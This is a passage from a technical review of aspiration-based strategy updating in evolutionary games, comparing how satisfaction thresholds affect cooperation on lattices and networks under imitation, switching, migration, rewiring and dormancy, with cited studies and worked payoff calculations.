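Everyone has the same aspiration, so a satisfied cooperator always earns more than a dissatisfied defector, and the payoff comparison favours cooperation. For the block of four, n = 2 and m = 1, so the block grows only if A is above b/4 (here 0.3) and no higher than 0.5. If A is 0.3 or lower, everyone at the edge is satisfied and the block neither grows nor shrinks.

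The formula also applies to a block of four defectors surrounded by cooperators. Each defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, while each adjacent cooperator has three and earns 3. Cooperators can convert the block if A is above b/2 and no higher than 0.75, which is possible only when b is below 1.5. If b is above 1.5 and A is at most 0.75, Liu and colleagues expect the defectors and cooperators to coexist.

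### Why A = 0.6 does better than 0.4, and 0.8 so much worse

A lone block grows at A = 0.4 and dies out at 0.6, yet a half-and-half population reaches higher cooperation at 0.6. The difference arises at the edges of larger clusters. Along a straight border, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector opposite has one and earns b. At both aspiration levels, the cooperators are satisfied and the defectors are not, so defectors along the border begin to switch. They don't all switch at once, so the new row of cooperators is incomplete and the border has steps in it.

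At a step, the last cooperator in the incomplete row has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. The defector next to it in that row also has two cooperating neighbours, one beside it and one behind, and earns 2b.

At A = 0.4 both are satisfied, so the step doesn't move. Cooperators can advance around such a defector but can't convert it, and many satisfied defectors remain in the gaps. This explains why cooperation stops rising at about 0.7.

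At A = 0.6, neither the defector nor the cooperator at the step is satisfied if b is below 1.2. With b = 1.1, the defector earns 2.2 and may compare itself with the cooperator behind it, who earns 3. Its overall chance of switching to cooperation is about 28% per round, while the cooperator at the step has about a 22% chance of switching to defection, so the row tends to fill with cooperators. Isolated defectors can still survive, since a defector with three or four cooperating neighbours is satisfied, but there are far fewer of them.

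With b = 1.3, the defector at the step earns 2.6 and is satisfied. The cooperator beside it still earns 2 and switches to defection about 25% of the time. Incomplete rows can now only shrink from their ends, so the border stops advancing. This causes the drop in cooperation at b = 1.2.

*Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with voluntary participation* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) adds a third strategy, staying out of the game, and gives a similar reason for the peak between A = 0.5 and A = 0.75. In that range, cooperators with three cooperating neighbours keep their strategy, form clusters and expand.

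When A is above 0.75, a cooperator is satisfied only if all four of its neighbours cooperate, so every cooperator next to a defector reconsiders its strategy. This matters most when the cooperator and the defector each have three cooperating neighbours. With b = 1.1, the cooperator earns 3 and the defector earns 3.3. Both would be satisfied at A = 0.6, but at A = 0.8 a player needs 3.2, so only the defector is satisfied. If the cooperator then compares itself with the defector, it copies the defector 95% of the time.

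Even a single defector in a population of cooperators can then spread. The defector earns 4b, while its four neighbours earn 3 each, and each neighbour picks the defector as a model a quarter of the time. At A = 0.75 or below, the neighbours would be satisfied with 3 and the defector would remain alone.

Greed harms cooperation on this lattice by removing the protection that satisfaction gives cooperators. Defectors inside a cluster earn more than the cooperators around them at any aspiration level, but only dissatisfied cooperators respond to this. If nobody can be satisfied, cooperators have only the payoff advantage of clustering, which fails at all but the smallest temptations.

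### Does the result depend on how the population starts?

The paper's abstract states that win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation "very robustly and independently of the initial conditions". Chu and colleagues repeat this as already proved for rules of this kind. But the paper's own results don't support the claim if it means that the final level of cooperation is the same whatever the initial conditions.

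At low aspirations, the final level of cooperation depends mostly on the initial level. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) explain the final level of 0.47 this way in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*. When 4A is above zero and no higher than 1, the only dissatisfied cooperators are those with four defecting neighbours. In a random mixture of half cooperators and half defectors, they make up 1/2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/32 of the population, or about 3%. They become defectors, which lowers cooperation from 0.50 to about 0.47. Nothing else changes, because dissatisfied defectors in this range have only other defectors to copy.

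The same reasoning works for any initial share of cooperators x, as long as they are scattered at random:

final share = x × (1 − (1 − x)⁴)

At an aspiration level of A = 0.2, a population that starts with 10% cooperators ends with about 3%, and one that starts with 90% ends with 90%. A society with low aspirations can therefore stay cooperative if nearly everyone cooperates at the outset, but it has no means of becoming more cooperative. Liu and colleagues take the result to mean that such a society can't be cooperative at all, because its members lack incentives.

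Liu and colleagues also worked through several small starting groups, with defectors everywhere else:

| Initial cooperators | They survive if | They spread if |
|---|---|---|
| One | A = 0 | Never |
| Two neighbours | A ≤ 0.25 | Never |
| A block of four | A ≤ 0.5 | b/4 < A ≤ 0.5 |
| Two adjacent rows across the lattice | A ≤ 0.75 | A ≤ 0.5 (and above b/4) |

With A = 0.4 and b = 1.2, two neighbouring cooperators disappear, while a block of four can take over most of the lattice. With A = 0.6, according to the paper, a random half-and-half mix of cooperators and defectors reaches nearly full cooperation, but a lone block of four cooperators dies out.

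The limit of 0.5 for the spread of two adjacent rows looks too strict. Their border is the same as the straight border described above, which advances at A = 0.6 if b is below 1.2. Clusters must also be able to expand at that aspiration level, or cooperation couldn't rise from half the players to nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues describe the expansion above 0.5 as "significantly restrained", which fits their main result better than a complete halt would. A small block is more fragile because it consists entirely of corners. A corner cooperator has at most two cooperating neighbours, so it is never satisfied when A is above 0.5. Every cluster surrounded by defectors has such corners, but most edge players in a large cluster have a third cooperating neighbour.

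A more defensible claim is that cooperation can grow from a group as small as four if the aspiration level is in the right range. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, studied the same problem with ordinary imitators, who have eight neighbours each and copy only players who earn more. Cooperators could invade if the cost of cooperating was less than about 15% of the benefit, but close to that limit they needed a cluster of about 60 to survive. The two cluster sizes aren't directly comparable because the games and neighbourhoods differ, but both studies find that the size of the first cluster can decide the outcome.

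Szabó and colleagues found that when players always imitate, the long-run level of cooperation doesn't depend on the initial state. These players keep reconsidering their strategies, so the effect of the initial state disappears with enough time and noise. Under win-stay-lose-learn, satisfied players keep their strategies, which makes the long-run level of cooperation more dependent on the initial state than it is under ordinary imitation.

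Removing the noise can have a similar effect without any aspirations. In *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013) simulated 10,000 players who always copy the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours. On a square lattice where each player had four neighbours, final cooperation was highest when about 15% of players cooperated at first. Most runs with fewer initial cooperators ended in full defection. With many more, cooperators survived but formed so many clusters that they hindered each other's growth, and defectors persisted between them.

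Shigaki and colleagues divide a typical run into two periods. In the first, defectors exploit scattered cooperators and cooperation falls. In the second, the surviving clusters of cooperators expand. *Spatial Invasion of Cooperation* (Langer, Nowak and Hauert, 2008) describes two similar stages when a few cooperators invade a population of defectors. The players near the cluster first settle into a local balance, and then the cluster grows outward at a steady pace. These stages help explain why cooperators can succeed at A = 0.6 when they start as a random half of the population but fail when they start as a single small block. A random mixture on a lattice of 10,000 or more sites contains many chance clusters of different sizes, and only some of them need to survive the first period.

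### What the pair approximation reproduces

Liu and colleagues checked their simulations against a partly analytical method called the pair approximation. It tracks the share of neighbouring pairs that consist of two cooperators, two defectors or one of each, rather than following individual players.

Strategies change when a player in a mixed pair copies its neighbour. For a defector that might copy a cooperator, the method goes through every combination of strategies among each player's three other neighbours. It estimates how common each combination is from the pair shares alone, works out both players' payoffs and applies the update rule. The probability of copying is zero if the defector's payoff meets its aspiration and follows the Fermi function otherwise. If a defector with k cooperators among its other three neighbours switches, the lattice gains k + 1 pairs of cooperators. The method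 treats cooperators that might switch to defection in the same way, and solving the resulting equations numerically gives the long-run share of cooperators.

The method does well at low aspirations. At A = 0 it matches the simulation exactly, but this is a weak test because no player ever changes strategy. It also reproduces the sudden change at A = 0.4, which is a stronger test. This is expected because the jumps depend on how many cooperating neighbours a player has, and the method counts those directly.

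Above A = 0.5 the predictions diverge from the simulations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of dissatisfied players, which brings the model closer to ordinary imitation. The pair approximation is known to perform poorly for ordinary imitation. At very low noise it predicts that imitators on a square lattice will sustain some cooperation until b is nearly 2, whereas in simulations by Szabó and colleagues the limit falls to 1. Their predictions came much closer to the simulations when they tracked two-by-two and three-by-three blocks of players instead of pairs.

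Larger blocks probably succeed because they capture how cooperators are arranged, while pair shares measure only how often cooperators adjoin one another. On a lattice, two neighbours of the same player often share another neighbour, forming a loop of four players. This lets four cooperators form a block, or one row of cooperators support the next. The pair approximation ignores these loops, which matter more above A = 0.5, where a cooperator needs three cooperating neighbours and what happens to it depends on whether it sits on a straight edge, at a step or at a corner.

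The method is also unsuitable for testing the claim about initial conditions. Fu and colleagues found that the initial arrangement of cooperators had little or no effect on the method's predictions, even in the prisoner's dilemma, where the size of the first cluster was crucial in their simulations.

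## Is a middling aspiration still best when players can leave, move or change partners?

In Liu and colleagues' lattice model, a dissatisfied player can only copy a neighbour. Other modellers have let dissatisfied players sit out, move away or drop a partner. Most still find that cooperation peaks at an intermediate aspiration level, but the peak has more than one cause and disappears under some conditions.

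On the fixed lattice, an aspiration level helps cooperation when it dissatisfies defectors more than cooperators. Letting players change whom they meet can also help, if the changes keep cooperators together or leave defectors with fewer people to exploit.

### Staying out of the game

In the model of Chu and colleagues, a player who stays out (a "loner") gets 0.3 from each of its four neighbours, so it always earns 1.2. Each neighbour also gets 0.3 from the loner. A loner earns more than a defector among defectors, who gets 0, but less than a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours, who gets 2. Dissatisfied players still imitate a random neighbour, who may be a loner.

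The population starts with a third of the players on each strategy, and the results fall into three ranges.

- **A up to 0.5.** Cooperation stays moderate. While A is below 0.3, loners are content and never come back. As in the two-strategy model at low aspirations, cooperation can only fall, from 0.33 at A = 0 to 0.31 at A = 0.15. At A = 0.3, where the loners' contentment ends, it recovers to 0.4 and then declines again.
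- **A between 0.5 and 0.75.** Cooperation is highest. Chu and colleagues report almost complete cooperation in this range, with the best results at temptations above about 1.2. Without loners, cooperation at A = 0.6 has already dropped at those temptations.
- **A above 0.75.** Cooperation settles at about 0.18. Cooperators beside a defector are no longer content, so defectors spread among cooperators. Loners spread among defectors, and cooperators spread among loners. This cycle, like rock-paper-scissors, keeps all three strategies alive.

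Greed therefore does less damage here than in the two-strategy model, where cooperation collapses at A = 0.8. The difference comes from the option of staying out. Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, had proposed voluntary participation as a way to avoid deadlock in mutual defection. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Dynamic-Win-Stay-Lose-Learn model with voluntary participation in social dilemma*, are more doubtful, because loners are never satisfied when aspirations are high and fixed, and so struggle to survive.

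Chu and colleagues report that at A = 2 cooperation survives only if b is below 1.05, the same limit as without loners. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, because players at A = 2 are ordinary imitators who can also stay out, so the cycle should still protect some cooperators.

### Going dormant

Players can also leave because they are dissatisfied. In Guo, Yang and Chen (2017), *Aspiration-induced dormancy promotes cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, players who fall short of their aspiration sit out for a fixed period and then return. Cooperation was again highest at an intermediate aspiration level.

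*Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* applies a similar idea to firms that play a snowdrift game over sharing resources. Two firms that share earn 1 each, and two that don't share earn 0. If only one shares, it earns 1 − r and the other earns 1 + r, where r is the relative cost of sharing. Dissatisfaction makes an active firm likely to go dormant and a dormant firm likely to become active. Active firms decide whether to share by imitating a partner or conforming to the majority of their active partners, regardless of how satisfied they are.

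On a lattice with four partners per firm, the share of active firms was about 0.2 at A = 0.5, 0.7 at A = 1.5 and 0.5 at A = 3. Large clusters of active cooperators formed only at A = 1.5.

The switching formula shows why. A dormant firm earns 0.4 per link, or 1.6 in total, which is well above an aspiration of A = 0.5. It therefore has only a 10% chance of becoming active each round, compared with 45% at A = 1.5 and 94% at A = 3. But at A = 3 active firms don't stay active for long. Even a firm that shares with three active sharers earns only 3, so it has a 50% chance of going dormant each round.

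The decline at low aspirations depends on the payoff that dormant firms receive. If they earned nothing, they would wake up 73% of the time at A = 0.5. The paper correctly attributes the decline to contented firms that rarely change state, but it doesn't mention that the dormant ones are content because of a payoff the modellers chose.

Dormancy also doesn't always increase cooperation. When r is small, cooperation is slightly higher if all firms must stay active. When r is large, cooperation falls to almost zero without dormancy and to about 0.15 with it, though the 0.15 includes dormant firms that would share if they became active again.

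### Moving away

In *Role of aspiration-induced migration in cooperation*, Yang, Wu and Wang (2011) left half the sites of a 100-by-100 lattice empty. A player whose average payoff per neighbour is below the aspiration level A moves to a random empty site next to its own. All players, satisfied or not, copy the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours. Aspirations therefore determine only whether players move, and a satisfied cooperator can still copy a defector, unlike in the model of Liu and colleagues.

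With b = 1.5, cooperation was highest when A was above 1/2 and no higher than 2/3. With b = 1.2, the best range was from 0.6 to 2/3. The limits at b = 1.2 follow from the payoffs:

- A defector with two neighbours, one of whom cooperates, averages b/2 = 0.6. It stays if A is 0.6 or lower and moves if A is higher.
- A cooperator with three neighbours, two of whom cooperate, averages 2/3. It stays if A is 2/3 or lower and moves if A is higher.

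Raising the aspiration level A past 0.6 thus makes more defectors move but no additional cooperators, while raising it past 2/3 makes cooperators at the edges of clusters move. At b = 1.5, cooperation disappears above 2/3 because players move so often that cooperators can't form clusters. At low aspirations, few players move, and clusters of cooperators and defectors remain unchanged side by side.

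The recovery can be slow. In a run with b = 1.5 and A = 0.6, cooperators fell from half the population to 3% within 16 rounds, then recovered to 30% by round 370 and 98% by round 3,000. Throughout the run, many more defectors than cooperators were moving. Defectors earn nothing from one another, so groups of them disperse. Some then reach a cluster of cooperators and copy a high earner there.

The benefit disappears abruptly. At b = 1.51, cooperation was highest when nobody moved. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that migration helps defectors invade clusters when b is above 1.5. Above that value, a defector with two cooperating neighbours also earns more than a cooperator with three.

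The best aspiration level also depends on crowding. With 80% of sites occupied and b = 1.5, the best range dropped to between 1/3 and 1/2, so an aspiration of 0.6, which is ideal on a half-empty lattice, is too high. Yang and colleagues also found peaks in cooperation on three kinds of irregular network and with other copying rules.

### Changing partners

*Aspiration-induced reconnection in spatial public goods game* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2012) models 2,500 players, each with four permanent neighbours and an average of four long-range links that can change. Each player takes part in a public goods game centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour. A cooperator divides a total contribution of 1 equally among these groups. If a player's payoff from the group centred on a long-range partner is below the aspiration level, here called E, the player drops that partner and links to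 someone at random. The player then imitates a neighbour under the Fermi rule, whether or not it has dropped a partner.

With r = 6, the results were:

| E | Rewiring | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | None | Dies out |
| 0.1 | A burst, then none | Spreads |
| 0.3 | Constant | Dies out |

At E = −0.1 almost everyone is content, because even a lone cooperator in a group of nine, the average size, gets about −0.04. To be content at E = 0.1, a player needs at least two cooperators among the other eight members of the group, and at E = 0.3 it needs at least five. In a random population of half cooperators and half defectors, those eight include fewer than two cooperators in about 4% of groups and fewer than five in about 64%.

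At E = 0.1, rewiring comes in a burst. Defectors do well at first and cooperation falls, until more groups have too few cooperators to satisfy their members. Players then leave those groups but stay in groups with enough cooperators. As cooperation recovers, everyone becomes content and rewiring stops. At E = 0.3, rewiring is constant. Players keep leaving groups that might have become cooperative, and clusters break up before they can grow.

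An aspiration of 0.3 can be met, since each group would get a payoff of about 0.56 per player if everyone cooperated. The population fails because it starts too far from full cooperation and its members don't stay together long enough to get there.

The peak may also be partly due to some players ending up with many more links than others, which happened at E = 0.1 but not at the other two levels. Zhang and colleagues argue that this helps cooperation because well-connected cooperators serve as examples to many neighbours. The peak is hard to make out when r is 7 or more, because cooperation then does well even on a network that never changes.

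Li, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration-Based Partner Switching Boosts Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found a similar pattern on random networks in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Moderate aspirations produced the most cooperation at most levels of temptation, though the aspiration level hardly mattered when temptation was low. Players in the model judge their total payoff, so a dissatisfied player can't tell which partner is responsible. Dropping a partner at random still produced more cooperation than a fixed network. Dropping poorer partners worked better, while favoring the removal of richer ones often severely reduced cooperation.

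In this model, a higher aspiration also makes a dissatisfied player more likely to rewire. The peak may therefore partly reflect the best speed of rewiring, which a modeller could have varied separately.

### Strengthening and weakening links

Instead of dropping a partner, a player can give the link between them less weight. In *Aspiration-based coevolution of link weight promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma* (Shen, Chu and colleagues, 2018), every link starts with a weight of 1. After each game, a player raises a link's weight if the payoff from it was at least the player's aspiration and lowers it otherwise, keeping the weight between 0 and 2. The player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from its links, each multiplied by that link's weight.

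Shen and colleagues set the aspiration level at α × b, where b is the payoff a defector gets from a cooperator. Two cooperators get 1 each, so they are both satisfied if α is no higher than 1/b. Above that, only a defector exploiting a cooperator is satisfied. With b = 1.4, the threshold is 0.714. In simulations that began with separate areas of cooperators and defectors, cooperation took over completely at α = 0.71 and died out at 0.72.

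Cooperation collapses because cooperators weaken their links to one another until the weights reach zero, and a cooperator then earns nothing even if all its neighbours cooperate. Defectors strengthen their links to the cooperators they exploit, and can earn up to 2b from each. Of these models, this one ties the harm of greed most directly to a single payoff, the reward for mutual cooperation.

It is less clear why cooperation does well below the threshold, because the rule doesn't cut defectors off from cooperators. Each player has its own weight for a link. When a cooperator lowers its weight for a link to a defector, its payoff from that link stays at zero, and the defector still raises its own weight. Once the weights have settled, cooperators' and defectors' payoffs have both doubled, so their ranking is unchanged.

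The advantage probably arises because links between cooperators in a cluster can last long enough to reach full weight, while a defector's victims often become defectors themselves, and its links to them then lose weight. Shen and colleagues found more cooperation when weights changed in larger steps, though the effect was weaker at high temptation. They attribute the increase to a higher average weight.

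"Intermediate" also covers a wide range of aspirations here. Each link gives a player a payoff of b, 1 or 0, so every aspiration above 0 and up to 1 leaves the same players satisfied. Aspirations on the low side of the peak are zero or less, and at those levels every link satisfies everyone.

### An exception among imitators

In *Willingness intensity and co-evolution of decision rationality depending on aspiration enhance cooperation*, Lu, Zhu and Dai (2023) kept the lattice fixed and made players more willing to revise their strategies the further they fell short of their aspiration. Players who fall short also become more sensitive to payoff differences over time. The game is a public goods game in groups of five, and a player needs a payoff of 5A to be satisfied.

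When players revised by switching to the other strategy, cooperation had a clear peak. With r = 6, it was about 92% at A = 0.7 and 51% at A = 0.9. A cooperator with one defector in its group earns 3.8, which is more than the 3.5 it needs at A = 0.7 but less than the 4.5 it needs at A = 0.9. With r = 7, the same cooperator earns 4.6, which is enough at A = 0.9, and Lu and colleagues found that cooperation was high again there.

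High aspirations increased cooperation when players revised their strategies by imitating a neighbour. This is the opposite of the usual claim about greedy imitators, but the game isn't much of a dilemma because, with r = 6 and five players, contributors get back 1.2 units for each unit they contribute. Very high aspirations restore ordinary imitation, and here cooperators who imitate can form clusters with high payoffs. Raising r reduced cooperation among imitators. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that players with higher payoffs have less reason to revise.

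The paper gives the same two figures for cooperation under the switching rule, 65% and 76%, once for r = 7 and once for r = 6, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

### Which cause produces the peak?

Selective dissatisfaction alone is enough to make cooperation peak at a middling aspiration. Nobody can change neighbours in the models of Liu and colleagues and Chu and colleagues, or under Lu and colleagues' switching rule, so the peak must come from who reconsiders their strategy.

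The rewiring model of Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence for selective association. Cooperators in the model are no easier to satisfy than defectors. With the same number of cooperating companions in an average-sized group, a cooperator earns about 0.04 less than a defector, and at both E = 0.1 and E = 0.3 the two need the same number of cooperating companions to be content. Players of both kinds leave groups with few cooperators, so who groups with whom changes even though a player's own strategy hardly affects whether it is dissatisfied. Li and colleagues also found that links between cooperators multiplied while other links became rarer, although their players ignore strategies when they rewire.

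Migration combines the two causes. Defectors are dissatisfied more often, and their moves break up groups of defectors while cooperators stay together. Dormancy probably works in a similar way. At A = 1.5 and r = 0.3, an active non-sharing firm whose partners are all active non-sharers earns 0 and goes dormant 95% of the time. A sharing firm with four active non-sharing partners earns 2.8 and goes dormant 7% of the time. The link-weight model fits neither description well, because its weights change how much players earn from their neighbours, not whom they meet.

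Cooperation can also peak at moderate aspirations when players can change whom they copy. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2011), *Aspiration-based learning promotes cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, players look for someone new to copy only if their payoff is below their aspiration, and cooperation is high across a range of moderate aspirations.

### How general is the peak?

The aspiration levels in these papers aren't on a common scale. Some apply to one game, some to an average and some to a total. Dividing each by what a player would earn under full cooperation allows a rough comparison:

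| What a dissatisfied player does | An aspiration that did well | A higher one that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a neighbour (b = 1.1) | 60% | 80% |
| Copies a neighbour, who may be staying out | 50–75% | Above 75% |
| Goes dormant or wakes up (r = 0.3) | 38% | 75% |
| Moves (b = 1.5, half the sites empty) | 50–67% | Above 67% |
| Rewires a link (r = 6) | 18% | 54% |
| Weakens a link (b = 1.4) | 99% | 101% |
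| Switches strategy (groups of five, r = 6) | 70% | 90% |

The aspirations that did well were all below the payoff from full cooperation, but the level that was too high varied between models. An aspiration of 60% did well on the fixed lattice, while 54% was already ruinous in the rewiring model.

We should also expect some kind of peak because of how modellers set up these comparisons. At very low aspirations nobody moves or rewires, and at very high ones everybody does so constantly. An intermediate level will do best whenever occasional change is better than both no change and constant change. The informative cases are those where an intermediate level isn't best, such as migration at b = 1.51, where no movement is best.

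Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, supported by payoff calculations that explain where cooperation jumps but not how high it will be. The modellers also set the same aspiration level for every player, so the simulations show which level would favour cooperation but not whether a population would reach it.

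## What happens when dissatisfied players switch instead of imitating?

Under win-stay-lose-shift, a player whose payoff falls short of its aspiration changes to the other strategy without looking at anyone else. Greed does much less harm under this rule, and a higher aspiration level often produces more cooperation.

In the simplest case, two players meet every round and update at the same time. With the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the outcomes are easy to work out by hand.

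| Aspiration level | What the pair ends up doing | Long-run payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Mutual cooperation if both start with it, otherwise mutual defection | 3 or 1 |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation from any start, within two rounds | 3 |
| Between 3 and 5 | Alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 2 |

The middle row is the Pavlov rule, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) defines by an aspiration level between P and R. Mutual defection dissatisfies both players, so both switch to cooperation, which satisfies them, and they keep cooperating. Two defectors who imitate can't make this switch because neither has a cooperator to copy. A greedy pair earns a third less than the Pavlov pair, but still twice as much as a pair stuck in mutual defection.

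In a large population, players who switch at the same time are usually not partners, so a player who tries cooperating often meets a defector. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain, but it doesn't disappear.

### The balance in a well-mixed population

Let x be the share of cooperators, and let g(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ωz)) be the self-evaluation rule's switching probability for a player whose shortfall (its aspiration minus its payoff) is z. Defectors become cooperators at a rate of (1 − x) g(A − πD), and cooperators become defectors at a rate of x g(A − πC). Cooperation settles where the two flows are equal:

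x / (1 − x) = g(A − πD) / g(A − πC)

Under imitation, both flows contained the factor x(1 − x), because a player had to meet someone with the other strategy before it could change. Switching requires no such meeting, so the factor is missing. When cooperators are rare, few players can stop cooperating and many defectors might start, so cooperation recovers from any low level.

In a prisoner's dilemma πD is larger than πC. Defectors therefore have the smaller shortfall, the right-hand side is below 1, and x is below one half. Writing out the logistic function shows what the aspiration level does:

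x / (1 − x) = (1 + exp(−ω(A − πC))) / (1 + exp(−ω(A − πD)))

As A rises, both exponential terms shrink towards zero and the ratio climbs towards 1. Cooperation therefore rises with greed and approaches one half.

The following example is this report's own working. A cooperator pays a cost of 1 to give its partner a benefit of 3, so R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0. Cooperators average 3x − 1 and defectors average 3x. With a selection intensity of 1, the balance gives:

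| Aspiration level | Share of cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Very high | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Imitators playing this game would end up with no cooperation and a payoff of 0. Among players who switch, greed leaves everyone better off, at least in the long run, because each player spends time both cooperating and defecting and so gets the population's average payoff. But even the greediest population averages only half of the payoff of 2 that each player would get under full cooperation.

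Players keep switching even though these shares stay steady. At A = 1, a cooperator earns about 0.19 and switches 69% of the time it gets the chance, while a defector earns 1.19 and switches 45% of the time. There are more defectors, so equal numbers switch in each direction. At very high aspirations, everyone switches at nearly every chance. Half the population then cooperates because players abandon both strategies equally often, not because greedy players have found cooperation worthwhile. In a prisoner's dilemma, any difference in switching rates between the two strategies would favour defection.

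At very low aspirations, the long-run figure can be misleading. With A = −10, a cooperator switches about once in 18,000 chances, so a population that starts out cooperative stays cooperative for a very long time before drifting down to 0.27.

### Weak selection, on any network

Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, worked out the same balance for a benefit of 1 and a cost of ρ. When the selection intensity β is small, it reduces to

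x ≈ 1/2 − βρ/8

The aspiration level has dropped out. In the example above with the selection intensity cut to 0.1, raising A from 0 to 3 moves cooperation only from 48.7% to 48.9%. (The approximation fails if the aspiration is so extreme that the shortfall multiplied by the selection intensity is no longer small.)

Du and colleagues had found the same independence from the aspiration level in finite populations. Earlier work had found that the level matters a great deal in infinite populations, and they attributed the difference to the randomness of finite populations. Selection intensity looks like the better explanation, because Lim and Wittek's formula is for an infinite population, and the earlier infinite-population analysis they cite assumed that dissatisfied players always switch, which is the strongest selection possible.

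The most general result of this kind comes from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*. Take any game with two strategies, A and B, where an A-player earns a against another A-player and b against a B-player, while a B-player earns c against an A-player and d against another B-player. Under weak selection, strategy A is the more common one in the long run if

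a + b > c + d

This holds on every network in which each player has at least one neighbour, including networks where some pairs interact more often than others. It also holds for any distribution of aspirations across players, as long as a player's aspiration doesn't depend on its current strategy.

At zero selection intensity, players ignore their payoffs and switch at random, so each is equally likely to be using either strategy, independently of its neighbours. On any network, an average of half a player's neighbours play A and half play B. Playing A therefore earns an average of (a + b)/2, and playing B earns (c + d)/2. If players become slightly sensitive to payoffs, they all stay a little longer with the same strategy, the one with the higher average payoff.

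When each strategy is the best reply to itself, this is the classical test of risk dominance. A strategy is risk dominant if it does better than the other against a partner who is equally likely to play either one. In a stag hunt, cooperation is risk dominant if the tipping point is below 50% cooperators.

For cooperation to be the more common strategy, R + S must exceed T + P. This is impossible in a prisoner's dilemma because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. The shortfall is payoff greed (T − R) plus payoff fear (P − S). Defection therefore stays more common however the players are connected and whatever their aspirations. Zhou and colleagues' simulations set S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 and vary R. With these values, cooperation should become the majority strategy when R exceeds 6, where the game is a stag hunt because R is greater than T. Simulations with 1,000 players confirmed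 this threshold on random, regular and scale-free networks (in scale-free networks, a few players have very many neighbours).

Imitation gives no such uniform answer. The general condition under weak selection is

σa + b > c + σd

where σ measures how much players with the same strategy tend to meet each other. Self-evaluation always gives σ = 1, meaning no clustering. Under imitation, σ depends on the network, the population size and the copying rule. Suppose a randomly chosen player gives up its strategy and takes over a neighbour's, with higher earners more likely to be copied. On a large network where everyone has four neighbours, σ is then 5/3. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the two sides of the condition are 5.67 and 5, so cooperation wins. Self-evaluating players in the same game get 3 and 5, and defection wins. But Zhou and colleagues also found that another copying rule, the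 pairwise payoff comparison used in Fermi imitation, never favours cooperation on any weighted network when selection is weak.

Players who switch instead of imitating can't be driven to universal defection, but they also lose the help that cooperators can get from clustering. Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016) found the same in *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas*, where aspirations change over time. Outcomes hardly depended on the network, and the players formed small checkerboard patterns instead of cooperative clusters.

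### Strong selection: frozen populations and sudden drops

When players respond sharply to their payoffs, the aspiration level matters again, and so does the starting point. In *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues simulated 10,000 well-mixed players with R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.5 and T = 1.5. Without noise, a satisfied player never switches, so once everyone is satisfied the population stays as it is, in what is called an absorbing state.

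Cooperators in this game earn an average of 1.5x − 0.5, and defectors earn an average of 1.5x. The table shows the long-run share of cooperators that these payoffs produce without noise (again this report's own calculation).

| A | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| −0.2 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
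| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When A = 0.3 and half the players cooperate at first, cooperators earn 0.25 and start switching to defection, while defectors earn 0.75 and stay. Defectors' payoffs fall along with cooperation, reaching 0.3 when 20% of players cooperate. Cooperation stops falling there because any further drop would leave defectors dissatisfied and make them start switching too. At A = 0.6, it stops falling at 40%. Greedier defectors need more cooperators around them to stay satisfied, so cooperation stops falling at a higher level.

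Greed can also destroy a high level of cooperation here, as the last column shows. A population with 90% cooperators is satisfied up to A = 0.85. Just above that level, cooperators begin to switch, and cooperation falls to one half but no further. This is the closest that switching players come to the standard claim.

The "one half" at high aspirations can take two forms. If players update one at a time, about half of them are cooperating at any moment. If they all update together, everyone switches in every round, so a population that starts with 90% cooperators alternates between 90% and 10%, averaging one half. *Self-questioning games and ping-pong effect in the BA network* (2007) had already described a similar ping-pong effect in a model whose players avoid getting trapped in universal defection by questioning their own strategies.

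A little noise makes the frozen states temporary. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues set the noise parameter to 0.02 and found that after 200 units of time, roughly the length of a laboratory experiment, the population looked much the same as it did without noise. In much longer runs, cooperation fell to a level that no longer depended on the starting point and was higher when aspirations were higher. An experimenter who stopped early could therefore mistake a slow decline for stable cooperation.

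With more noise (0.1 or 0.5), cooperation no longer rises steadily with the aspiration level. This seems to be because Aguilar-Janita and colleagues divide each player's gap between payoff and aspiration by the largest gap possible for that player's strategy. When aspirations are far below every payoff, the scaled gap is close to 1 for both strategies, so cooperators and defectors switch equally often and cooperation returns to about one half. The plain logistic rule doesn't scale the gap, and in the earlier example it gave a cooperation level of 0.27 at very low aspirations.

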